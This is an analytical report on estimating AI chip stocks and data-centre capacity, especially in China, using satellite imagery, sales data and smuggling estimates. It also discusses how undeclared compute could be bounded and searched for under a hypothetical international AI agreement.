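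Bloomberg confirmed that there was a construction site on the outskirts of Yiwu, according to The Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*. That headline goes further than the evidence, because neither a construction site nor a tender for chips shows that any chips arrived. The project documents don't explain how the developers meant to get the chips, according to The Decoder. Bloomberg's *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips* found no evidence that China had amassed that many or could. The companies and Chinese officials declined to comment. Nvidia replied that smuggled products are no basis for an efficient data centre.

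Whether the plan was realistic depends on how many restricted chips were already in China. Two former US officials put the number at about 25,000, according to *China's ambitious AI push faces supply roadblock in Nvidia chip haul* (2025), which is less than a quarter of the 115,000 the plan needed. But Epoch AI has since estimated that smugglers brought in about 169,000 chips in 2024 alone. If that is right, the developers could have found enough, though only by taking a large share of the supply.

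Smaller projects would be harder to check. The energy company Nyocor's first 250 servers would hold about 2,000 chips and need less than 3 megawatts, too little to recognise from outside. A report carried by LexisNexis describes a tender from a county government's company in Jiangsu province for 48 servers with 384 H200s. An analyst would not be able to confirm their delivery from a satellite image either.

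### Empty racks and idle chips

Even where chips are easy to get, a finished data centre may not be full. Chinese local governments encouraged a building boom in 2023 and 2024, with more than 500 projects announced and at least 150 completed by the end of 2024, according to TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers*. Several figures suggest that much of this capacity was unused, but they measure different things.

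The lowest utilisation figure comes from The Star's *Tech war* (October 2024), which cited a report by the State Information Centre, a government research body, putting processor use on privately held servers below 5 per cent. That figure is for CPUs, the ordinary processors in a server, not AI chips. In early 2025 MIT Technology Review cited Chinese outlets' reports that up to 80 per cent of the new computing capacity was idle. In mid-2025 TechRadar's *Like with EVs, China could flood its domestic market* reported that many data centres ran at only 20 to 30 per cent of capacity. Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* reported that the authorities were planning a national network to sell the surplus.

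When estimating capacity, it matters whether chips are idle or absent. Suppose a building has power and cooling for 10,000 chips. If it holds 10,000 but customers rent only 2,000, its capacity is still 10,000 chips, and an estimate based on the cooling equipment is correct. If it holds only 2,000, the same estimate is five times too high. Reports of a glut seldom make clear whether the chips are idle or absent.

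Demand has grown since then. When the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, it ran out of computing capacity and put new subscribers on a waiting list. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Tom's Hardware) also cites a source saying that buyers were waiting several months for Chinese AI chips. The government's five-year energy plan, released in late June, drops the previous plan's references to building data centres and refers repeatedly to "computing power" instead (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). So the figures from 2024 and 2025 are probably too low for good AI chips today. They may still hold for older halls in remote places, and one company's waiting list can't replace a national figure.

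### Four sites from above

Chinese data centres can also look different from American ones because their substations are often indoors. The Federation of American Scientists suggests several reasons, including noise, temperature control and the use of gas-insulated switchgear, which is much more compact than the open-air kind. An analyst can follow the power lines to such a building but can't count the transformers inside, and comparing its size with that of an open-air substation, as the federation did at Colossus, would be misleading.

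Abundant electricity is weak evidence of how many chips China has. Data centres use only 1.68 per cent of the country's power, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, and many of them are near power stations because the government has steered them towards cheap energy. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* maps clusters of these data centres and the nearby substations and power plants, which is useful for finding sites but not for estimating how many chips they hold.

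Satellite images can show which parts of a site have cooling on the scale that AI servers need. At Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, builders began clearing land for three zones in October 2023, but only two later received such cooling, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. An estimate based on roof area would include the third zone too.

Epoch AI also looks for signs that a finished building is running. In March 2026 one building at Horinger had its cooling towers, but no vapour rose from them and a crane still stood over the roof, so Epoch AI did not count it. By May there were cars outside, and some of the fans had coloured smears, which turning blades leave because satellites record different colours at slightly different moments. Epoch AI counted the building from then on.

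Turning fans show that there is heat to remove, but the racks may be only partly full. Epoch AI therefore multiplies each building's capacity by about 76 per cent, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area. This gives 81,000 H100-equivalents in November 2026. The estimate would be about 107,000 if every rack were full, and about 27,000 if a quarter were. The 76 per cent is an average for a whole district, like the average living space in the German population estimate, so Huawei's own buildings may be fuller or emptier.

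A December 2025 image of Alibaba's site in Zhangbei, north-west of Beijing, showed snow in the fan openings of some chillers on two of the six buildings. Warm air from working chillers would have melted it. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* still counts those two buildings and a third as operating from January 2026, because Epoch AI expected the builders to have finished installing the cooling by then. The report's latest image dates from December 2025, so half of the site's estimated capacity depends on this expectation.

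| Site | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| VNET, Ulanqab | 221 | 123,000 | 557 |
| Huawei, Horinger | 170 | 81,000 | 476 |
| Huawei, Wuhu | 197 | 53,000 | 269 |
| Alibaba, Zhangbei | 169 | 32,000 | 189 |
| Total | 757 | 289,000 | 382 |

Zhangbei has about the same power as Horinger, but its estimated computing capacity is well under half as large because Epoch AI assumes that Alibaba uses Nvidia's H20, a chip slowed down to comply with US rules. If Alibaba had filled Zhangbei with the Huawei Ascend 910Cs that Epoch AI assumes at Ulanqab, the site would have about 94,000 H100-equivalents. H100-equivalents also undervalue the H20, which has a lot of fast memory and may serve users' requests better than an H100 does.

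The Ulanqab estimate relies on even less direct evidence. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* names ByteDance, TikTok's owner, as a possible owner of the chips but marks this as speculative. It also assumes each building opens three months after completion. Official notices can sometimes replace such guesses. At Horinger, a local government announced in September 2026 that the builders had filed for completion approval on another building, and Epoch AI used the date to predict a December opening.

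### Counting chips instead of buildings

The other way to estimate China's capacity is to count the chips its companies have bought, smuggled or made. Aqib Zakaria did this in spring 2026 in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* and also estimated how many chips Chinese companies could use in other countries.

| Source of chips | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
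| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese manufacturers | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Use of chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The first three rows cover the chips inside China and add up to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. The figure for legal imports is the most certain because Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report their sales. These imports include about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei accounts for some 700,000 of the Chinese-made total, with Alibaba, Cambricon, Baidu and others far behind. Zakaria converted these chips at their advertised speeds, but warns that they may run slower in practice.

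Smuggling is much harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates a total of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This figure blends two estimates of the same flow. One uses indictments and news investigations to count chips that left legitimate supply chains, and has a median of 530,000. The other multiplies the number of grey-market dealers in China by the amount each sells, and has a median of 700,000.

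The known cases on the first list add up to 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for nearly nine-tenths. In one, US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of servers. In the other, the Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Courts have not ruled on most of the allegations, and the 50,000 missing chips may not all have gone to China.

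Epoch AI then has to guess what share of smuggling is detected, and its guesses range from 10 to 80 per cent. If 200,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China, the true total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and 2 million at 10 per cent. A single case can change such an estimate substantially. News of the Supermicro case raised Zakaria's median for smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

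Trade statistics offer a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. A gap this large is consistent with smuggling through Malaysia, although two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons.

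Physical inspections are not conclusive either. Bloomberg Government's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays an account from unnamed sources of how the Chinese developer DeepSeek obtained restricted chips. Intermediaries reportedly installed the chips in data centres abroad, waited for the server makers to inspect them, then took the machines apart and shipped them to China. If so, even an accurate count during the inspection would not have shown where the chips ended up.

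Nick Corvino, also of ChinaTalk, estimated the total from how much computing China's developers need to train models and serve users. He also got 2.8 million, and the two did not discuss their estimates until both had finished. The agreement is encouraging, though Corvino says that he guessed a good deal and that both could be wrong. It is also hard to reconcile with the reports of a glut. If many Chinese chips were idle, a count of chips should be well above an estimate of the computing in use, unless that estimate already allows for idle time.

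Chinese chip factories are unlikely to change this mismatch quickly. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it can't get enough high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chip. Feith, of the Hudson Institute, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s this year. At about 2.5 H100s per B300, that is 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents.

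### Official totals

China's government publishes its own totals, usually in exaflops. One exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second, about the peak speed of 1,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic.

*China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (Strider and SCSP, 2025) reports that China's goal for 2025 was 105 exaflops of AI computing. In June 2024, a research institute under the industry ministry put the country's total at 246 exaflops, but that included computing of every kind. A year later, officials gave a figure of 788 exaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, equal to about 800,000 H100s, according to Tao's *China's AI compute centers* (2025). A reader of Zakaria's article then pointed to a speech on the National Data Administration's website that gives a figure of 1,590 exaflops for AI computing by the end of 2025.

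If the last figure is also for 16-bit arithmetic, it is equivalent to 1.6 million H100s, close to Zakaria's 1.8 million inside China. But China would then have doubled its AI computing in six months by adding the equivalent of 800,000 H100s, about as much as all the Chinese-made chips in his count. The market research firm IDC had projected only 1,037 exaflops for the same date. A change in what officials count, or in the number format, seems more likely than such rapid growth. It is also unclear whether officials include smuggled chips.

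Analysts could use a reliable official figure as a control total for China's sites, but they would first need to know what it covers.

### Most of the chips have no known address

The four sites in the table above have 289,000 H100-equivalents, about a sixth of Zakaria's median for chips inside China. Even if every category of chips were at the low end of his range, the four sites would hold only a quarter of the total. The real share is probably smaller than a sixth, because the site figures are from late 2026 and his count is months older.

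This is why the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the computing at verified Chinese systems as a lower bound. Globaia's *The Build-out* makes the same point about Epoch AI's list, which included three Chinese sites out of 86 in September 2026. Many of the unlocated chips are probably in the hundreds of smaller data centres from the building boom, or in telephone companies' halls that no outsider has studied.

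The chip count can also test the site estimates. Ulanqab's 123,000 H100-equivalents would require about 160,000 Ascend 910Cs, a quarter of Zakaria's count. That many could have gone to one campus, particularly if ByteDance is behind it. But if analysts found several more sites of this size and assumed the same chip at each, the total would soon exceed Zakaria's count, and they would have to conclude that some of the buildings were partly empty or held something else.

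### Chips used from abroad

A Chinese developer can use chips outside China. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300s and had also "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models", according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3*. This is an accusation, and Kratsios did not say for certain what Moonshot used the Thai servers for. The Commerce Department is formally investigating Chinese companies' access to such chips, Schwartz reports in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*.

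Renting abroad is often legal. ByteDance has leased H100 servers in Malaysia from a cloud company called Aolani since February 2025, and has since arranged to use newer Blackwell chips there, according to *ByteDance's $2.5 Billion Malaysia Play Exposes the Limits of AI Export Controls* (2026). Nvidia says this is allowed if the cluster's owner followed export rules when building it. In June 2026, US officials worried that Chinese companies had legally bought Blackwell servers through subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia, and issued guidance to stop such purchases, according to Creative Collaboration's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (2026).

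Zakaria's estimate that Chinese customers use just over a million H100-equivalents located abroad is the least certain part of his total. He added up reported clusters, mostly in South-East Asia, then multiplied by a factor to account for unreported ones. The four big American cloud companies would not tell him how much of their computing serves Chinese customers. The theoretical limit is far higher. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available for anyone to rent, though most of those surely serve other customers.

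Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies could use these chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over such distances. One of his readers objected that delay is hardly a barrier to training. This is probably right, because the chips have to exchange data quickly with each other but not with a developer in Beijing. The reader thought Chinese limits on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

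By Zakaria's median estimates, Chinese developers can use over 50% more computing capacity than there is in China. Satellite images can't confirm this, because a rented data centre looks the same whoever the tenant is. Epoch AI estimates that DayOne Nusajaya, a site in Malaysia just across the strait from Singapore, has 473 megawatts of IT power, more than twice as much as Ulanqab. A count by territory assigns all of that capacity to Malaysia, even if some of its users are in China.

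The US government requires Chinese buyers of the H200 to use it only inside China, but the Chinese government has told the country's technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware mainly for their operations abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. A company that follows the Chinese instruction will have to rent or buy its Nvidia chips in other countries, and estimates based on buildings in China will not include them.

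## Chips sold set against chips located

Analysts know much more about how many AI chips exist than about where they are, both in China and elsewhere. A few companies design nearly all of the chips, and most of those companies publish accounts, so worldwide sales are the closest thing to a control total for AI computing capacity. But the sales total is itself an estimate, based mainly on revenue and prices.

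### From revenue to a number of chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* tracks deliveries by the largest chip designers, including Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. For Nvidia, which sells the most, the calculation is

chips of one type = revenue from AI hardware × that type's share of the revenue ÷ average price

Nvidia reports the revenue every quarter, and its comments to investors show roughly how that revenue divides among generations of chips. The price per chip is less certain. For the H100 in 2024, Epoch AI uses a range of $25,000 to $32,000, drawn from press reports and analysts' estimates. Sales of $10 billion would mean 400,000 chips at the lower price and about 310,000 at the higher one.

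Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has given totals that can be used to check Epoch AI's model. He said that through October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million newer Blackwell chips, excluding China. The model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. A Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the model's total was about 850,000 H100-equivalents below Nvidia's. Huang's figures were round, but this is still a large gap for the company with the best-documented sales.

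Google gets its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, which earned about $20 billion from AI chips and networking in 2025. Roughly 65 per cent of that came from custom chips, and Google probably accounted for about nine-tenths of the custom-chip revenue, or nearly $12 billion. Epoch AI estimates the price of a TPU by adding Broadcom's profit margin to an estimate of what the chip costs to make. Its estimate for the TPU v7 is about $12,000, while one research firm puts the price at $8,000. At the lower price, the same money would buy 50 per cent more chips.

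Epoch AI at first relied partly on its own estimates of data centres to count Amazon's chips. It estimated that two sites in Indiana and Mississippi held about 1 million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, then guessed what share of all Trainium2s these were to reach a total of 2.5 million. In February 2026 Amazon announced that it had 1.4 million. The figure for the two sites may well have been right, since it fits within Amazon's total, but the guess about their share made Epoch AI's total 1.8 times Amazon's.

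Most of Epoch AI's intervals for sales extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Errors for different companies partly cancel in the world total, but a mistake about Nvidia's prices would not, because Nvidia supplies most of the computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* first put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI now puts the total at about 20 million by the end of 2025, more than half of it sold that year.

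### What the factories could have made

Production limits offer a check on these totals. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which only three companies make in quantity, and a packaging process called CoWoS, which joins the memory to the processor. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates that process. Epoch AI converted its sales estimates for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon into the memory and packaging those chips would have needed, then compared the results with the industry's output.

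In 2025 the four companies used about 87 per cent of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity and 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory. In the first quarter they used 99 per cent of the packaging capacity. If they had sold many more chips than Epoch AI estimates, TSMC could not have packaged them. This check is looser for the rest of the year, when they used between 83 and 86 per cent.

The unused remainder includes idle capacity, components in storage and any error in the estimates as well as other companies' chips, so it does not measure how many chips those companies made. A large remainder can still reflect actual shipments to other buyers. In the last quarter of 2024, more than a third of the world's high-bandwidth memory went to none of the four companies, as Chinese buyers stockpiled it before American export restrictions took effect in December. The remainder fell to 15 per cent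 in the next quarter. Epoch AI could attribute the jump to stockpiling only because it had separate reports of the shipments.

The sales total leaves out several chip designers, including Meta, Microsoft, Intel and Cerebras. Epoch AI thinks their chips together provide less than 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Even so, 10 per cent of 20 million H100-equivalents is 2 million, about twice the capacity of Stargate Abilene.

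### Tracing chips to their owners

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the sales total among companies. Nvidia has told investors that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI splits that half among them using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's capital spending. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that the five American hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents.

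CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, is easier to estimate because it has published both its chip count and its power. In 2024 it added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts, or 1,472 watts per chip. Epoch AI's method for data centres gives 1,454 watts for an H100. The close match is good evidence that analysts can convert IT power to a chip count if they know the type of chip.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use Epoch AI's ownership data to estimate how many chips might have unknown owners. Of 20.2 million chips, they count 15.7 million with a named owner. They attribute 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. They expect that further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough limit on the size of the largest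 hidden cluster.

Koopmanschap and Barten give their figures in chips, but the figures match Epoch AI's totals in H100-equivalents. A million H100-equivalents could be as few as 400,000 Blackwell chips.

The proposed limit also depends on ownership data being accurate to within a million H100-equivalents, and the data have not always been that accurate. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other" category, which inflated both that category and the world total by about a million H100-equivalents (Epoch AI, *Changelog*, 2026). The error was about as large as the number of chips that Koopmanschap and Barten think may still have no identified owner after further tracing.

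Chips with known owners can also be hidden. Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are in the traced column, but that column doesn't show which buildings they are in. The limit of a million therefore applies only if none of the large, known owners is hiding chips. Some of the "other" category is also known, since it includes companies such as Tesla, which told investors that it had 120,000 H100-equivalents for training in September 2025.

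The figure for China appears to leave out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI puts at a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents. Someone outside China had to buy those chips first, and Epoch AI assumes the largest owners were not among the buyers. Counting the chips under China would therefore raise its share of the remainder to about 1.8 million and lower the "other" share to about 2.7 million, without changing the world total.

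All these ownership figures describe the end of 2025, and the stock has grown a lot since. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, 2026 would add some 25 million H100-equivalents to the earlier 20 million, bringing the stock to roughly 45 million. If the remainder has grown in proportion, it is now about 10 million, up from 4.5 million.

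The same page gives a newer breakdown by country, based on customs records and domestic production. Since 2022, 72 per cent of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. These shares describe where chips went, so they can't simply replace the ownership figures. But they are closer to what a national regulator needs, which is a total for its own territory.

### The share at known sites

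Knowing a chip's owner or country does not tell us which building it is in. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled a list of more than 500 systems from public sources and estimated that it covered 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. In November 2025 Epoch AI's list included 13 large American sites with about 15 per cent of the AI computing power delivered worldwide. Epoch AI estimated that by 3 December 2026 its list covered 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 30 to 79 per cent.

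| Date | What the list covered | Share of world AI computing power |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Over 500 AI supercomputers | 10–20% |
| November 2025 | 13 large American data centres | about 15% |
| 3 December 2026 | Large data centres worldwide | 46% (30–79%) |

The March 2025 figure comes from a different list with different rules, so it is not part of the same series. TechSpot reported the November 2025 figure of 15 per cent as the hidden share, but it was the share that Epoch AI had found. Koopmanschap and Barten cited the 15 per cent alongside their total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI had measured it against a total of about 15 million. The 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the 13 sites are only 12 per cent of 20.2 million.

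The share of chips that Epoch AI has located has risen sharply to 46 per cent, but the number it hasn't located has probably almost doubled. If the world's stock is now about 45 million H100-equivalents, about 21 million are located and about 24 million are not, up from about 12.5 million unlocated in late 2025. Epoch AI added many sites, but chip companies also delivered a great many new chips, a large part of them to giant campuses that are easy to see. The higher share therefore doesn't mean that Epoch AI has found most of the chips that were missing a year earlier.

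The stock of 45 million is an extrapolation, but the power capacity of the known sites supports it. The sites on Epoch AI's list have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. Twenty-one million H100-equivalents at those sites would be about 1,340 per megawatt, which is close to Stargate Abilene's density of about 1,240.

### Ordinary reasons for having no address

Much of the unlocated capacity is probably at smaller and older sites, which Epoch AI's list mostly leaves out. These include many data halls full of early H100s and their predecessors.

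Other chips are in rented space. Dozens of small cloud companies, known as neoclouds, may own most of the Nvidia chips in the "other" category. A neocloud can put a few thousand chips in one hall of a building it shares with banks and web hosts, and the cooling units outside serve all the tenants. Sales to Nvidia's "sovereign AI" customers made up another 15 per cent of its data-centre revenue in 2025. These customers are mostly companies building AI capacity in countries such as Canada, France and the Netherlands, generally with their government's public support, so they have little reason to hide.

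Some of the chips sold were not yet in a data centre. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which is often a company that assembles servers. Assembly, shipping and installation can then take weeks or months. If they take three months, as Epoch AI assumes in its site estimates, the growth rate given above implies that about 8 million H100-equivalents, nearly a fifth of the world's stock, would be sold but not yet installed. Epoch AI describes its 46 per cent as a share of deployed capacity, so that figure may already allow for some of this delay.

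Epoch AI's total includes chips that have broken or been replaced. This matters little so far because recent sales are much larger than old ones, but it will matter more once owners start to scrap the millions of H100s they bought in 2023 and 2024.

All of these reasons can apply to chips that their owners have declared. A regulator could have a full declaration from the owner of a 5-megawatt hall that no outside analyst has noticed.

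### A lower and an upper bound

Suppose that an agreement required owners to declare their chips, which no law or treaty now does worldwide. Let D be the capacity they declared, V the capacity that analysts estimate at visible sites, and S the supply of chips that exist. The true stock should be at least V and at most S. The undeclared capacity U then lies between two differences:

V − D ≤ U ≤ S − D

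The lower bound holds only if the visible estimate is not too high. The upper bound holds only if the supply figure includes every source of chips and the declarations are not inflated.

Suppose supply (S) is 20 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval from 17 to 23 million, and visible capacity (V) is 9 million, with an interval from 7.5 to 11 million. These intervals are invented, and the one for V is much narrower than Epoch AI's interval for the located share. The cautious lower bound uses the low end of V, and the cautious upper bound uses the high end of S. If each interval leaves out 5 per cent at either end, both bounds will hold at least 90 per cent of the time.

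| Declared (millions of H100-equivalents) | V − D, central | Cautious lower bound | S − D, central | Cautious upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2.5 | 15 | 18 |
| 12 | −3 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| 19.5 | −10.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

If owners declare only 5 million chips, the regulator can be fairly sure that at least 2.5 million more are undeclared. If they declare 12 million, which is more than analysts can see, the lower bound on undeclared chips is zero, but some owners could still be hiding 11 million.

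In the last row, owners have declared nearly all the chips, and the central estimate of supply leaves half a million unaccounted for. But supply could be as low as 17 million, which is less than owners have declared, or as high as 23 million. The half million may be undeclared chips or an error in the assumed price of a chip.

The declarations would have errors of their own, for example in converting different chips to H100-equivalents. If supply is uncertain by 3 million and declarations by 1 million, and the errors are independent, the combined error is

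√(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.2 million

An undeclared stock smaller than this would not stand out in the totals, but it could still be very large. One million H100s running at 40 per cent of their 16-bit speed could perform 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold, in about three days.

Comparing declarations with individual sites can give a better lower bound. A data centre with working AI servers that appears in no declaration is evidence of undeclared capacity, however uncertain the world total. But adding up only the sites where the visible estimate exceeds the declaration tends to overstate undeclared capacity, because it counts the estimates that are too high and ignores those that are too low. Suppose every owner is honest, and 80 per cent of the visible estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, as with Epoch AI's power figures. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, adding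 only the excesses would produce a false undeclared stock of about 12 per cent of the true capacity.

The result also depends on whether owners, users or both must declare computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* distinguishes the computing that AI developers use from the computing they own. If Oracle declared Abilene as its owner and OpenAI declared it as its user, a regulator who missed the overlap would count about a million H100-equivalents twice. Both bounds would then be about a million too low, which could hide an undeclared site as large as Abilene.

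To keep the upper bound valid, the regulator would need to start from chips made instead of chips sold. Sales figures leave out unsold stock, and Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025, according to a Reuters report that Epoch AI cites. The regulator would also have to add chips from designers that Epoch AI doesn't track. Retired chips can stay in the total, because they loosen the bound without making it invalid.

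A national upper bound is harder to establish than a worldwide one because it has to include legal imports, smuggled chips and domestic production, and subtract only the exports that the regulator can confirm. The figure of 50,000 chips missing from the cloud company Megaspeed's sites comes from a similar subtraction on a smaller scale, the chips it imported minus the chips counted on site. It is an upper bound on how many went elsewhere only if both counts are right.

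### Spreading the remainder over candidate sites

An analyst who has an unlocated remainder, R, and a list of buildings that might contain it could divide it as a population mapper divides a census count:

chips at a site = R × weight of the site ÷ sum of the weights of all candidate sites

Each building's weight could be its likely IT power minus the power its known equipment uses. The 9,946 data centres that Xie and colleagues listed would be a reasonable starting set of candidates. The division would work better one owner at a time, since the ownership estimates provide a separate control total for each large company. Google's TPUs, for example, should go only to buildings that Google owns or rents. Epoch AI's interval for those TPUs is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, so this total is far less certain than a census count.

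Such a map could help an inspector decide where to look first, and it could also reveal that the list of candidate buildings is incomplete. Suppose a company is estimated to have 400,000 unlocated H100-equivalents, but those buildings have only 150 megawatts of IT power in total. The map would then show nearly 2,700 H100-equivalents per megawatt, about twice as many as at Abilene. Unless the company has unusually efficient chips, either the estimate of its holdings is too high or it has other sites.

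The map would not show that any particular building contains AI chips. Suppose it divides a remainder of 100,000 chips equally among ten similar buildings, putting 10,000 in each. If all the chips are in one building and the other nine are warehouses or ordinary server halls, the map is wrong about every building, even though its cells add up to exactly 100,000. The map would look the same if the chips were in an eleventh building that is not on the list.

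Inspecting one building would improve the map. If the inspector found no chips there, the analyst could remove it and assign about 11,100 chips to each of the other nine. But those higher figures would still come only from the total and the size of the buildings, without any new evidence from inside the nine.

The method might be more reliable for regions than for buildings. In the Namibian test of WorldPop's model, most of the people the model had placed in cells with no homes were no longer misplaced once the researchers used larger cells. Errors in placing chips would cancel out in the same way only if the building that held the chips was in the same region as the buildings they were wrongly assigned to. That is much less likely for chips than for people, because a company can put its next data centre on another continent.

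Analysts could test the allocation on sites whose owners have disclosed their chips. They would total the chips at those sites, divide that total among the sites by power, and compare the results with the disclosures. A close match would give some confidence in the method for large, recent campuses, but little for old halls, rented rooms and small sites, where most of the unlocated chips probably are.

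## Searching for undeclared sites under an international agreement

An inspector could use a map of unlocated chips to decide which buildings to visit first. An international limit on AI training would require much stronger evidence, because each government would want to be confident that the others had declared all their large data centres. No such agreement exists, but researchers have written detailed proposals for one, and most include a search by satellite.

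Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of these proposals. They think any agreement must keep monitored data centres within the rules, make sure new chips go only to those centres, and find existing chips elsewhere. Six of the eight proposals use satellites for this search. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search to fail first if the limit on computing falls, because smaller sites are harder to find.

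### Looking for buildings or following chips

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the methods covered in *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) include satellite and aerial surveillance, electricity monitoring, protection for whistleblowers, inspections of chip factories and a register of chip locations. If any of these raised suspicion, inspectors could carry out a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspect site whether or not its owner has declared it.

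A year later, Baker and colleagues described six layers of checks in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Some rely on mechanisms on the chips, some on equipment outside them, and some on the people who work with them. The methods also include satellites and aircraft, but most of the other checks need access to a data centre, which has to be found first.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) would monitor both chips and data centres, but they would rely mainly on tracking chips, which they expect to be more reliable. Few companies can make the chips, so governments would have few factories to watch. Chips are also more closely tied than buildings to the activity that an agreement would limit. Secret data centres may be hard to find, and the size of any single building will matter less as companies get better at training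 one model across several data centres.

They describe two ways to keep track of a chip. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave, which could start immediately if governments granted access. Alternatively, a chip's response times to servers around the world could prove roughly where it is, but this would need new or modified chips with better protection against tampering.

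Tracking works very well for chips on a list. Suppose a country has declared 20 million chips, and 100,000 of them, or 0.5 per cent, are not where the list says they are. An inspector who picks n chips at random and asks to see them will discover at least one missing chip with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ

This reaches 90 per cent at n = 460. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) makes a similar calculation for a world with 2.5 billion AI chips. About 58,000 checks a year would give a 90 per cent chance of detecting a violation involving 100,000 chips, and about 580,000 checks would do the same for 10,000.

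Checking declared chips will not reveal those that an owner left out of its declaration. Governments could register new chips at the factory, but this would not cover existing chips, about half of which outside analysts have not located. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if governments tracked all new chips successfully, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. This makes an expensive search easier to justify, but a site missed at the start could remain undetected.

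### How small a site a search can find

Koopmanschap and Barten consider sites of four sizes. The largest has 100,000 H100-equivalents and needs roughly 100 megawatts. They think it would be difficult but not impossible to hide.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 10 megawatts by one estimate, and satellites can usually find it if nobody is hiding it. Data centres of this size tend to have cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have cooling towers, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do. A 10-megawatt data centre fits into about 2,000 square metres, so a row of cooling towers beside it would be unusual for a building of that size.

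At 1,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1 megawatt, cooling equipment no longer distinguishes a site, because air-cooled chillers are enough and hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have the same machines. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre container, and its cooling looks like the packaged air-conditioning units on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings.

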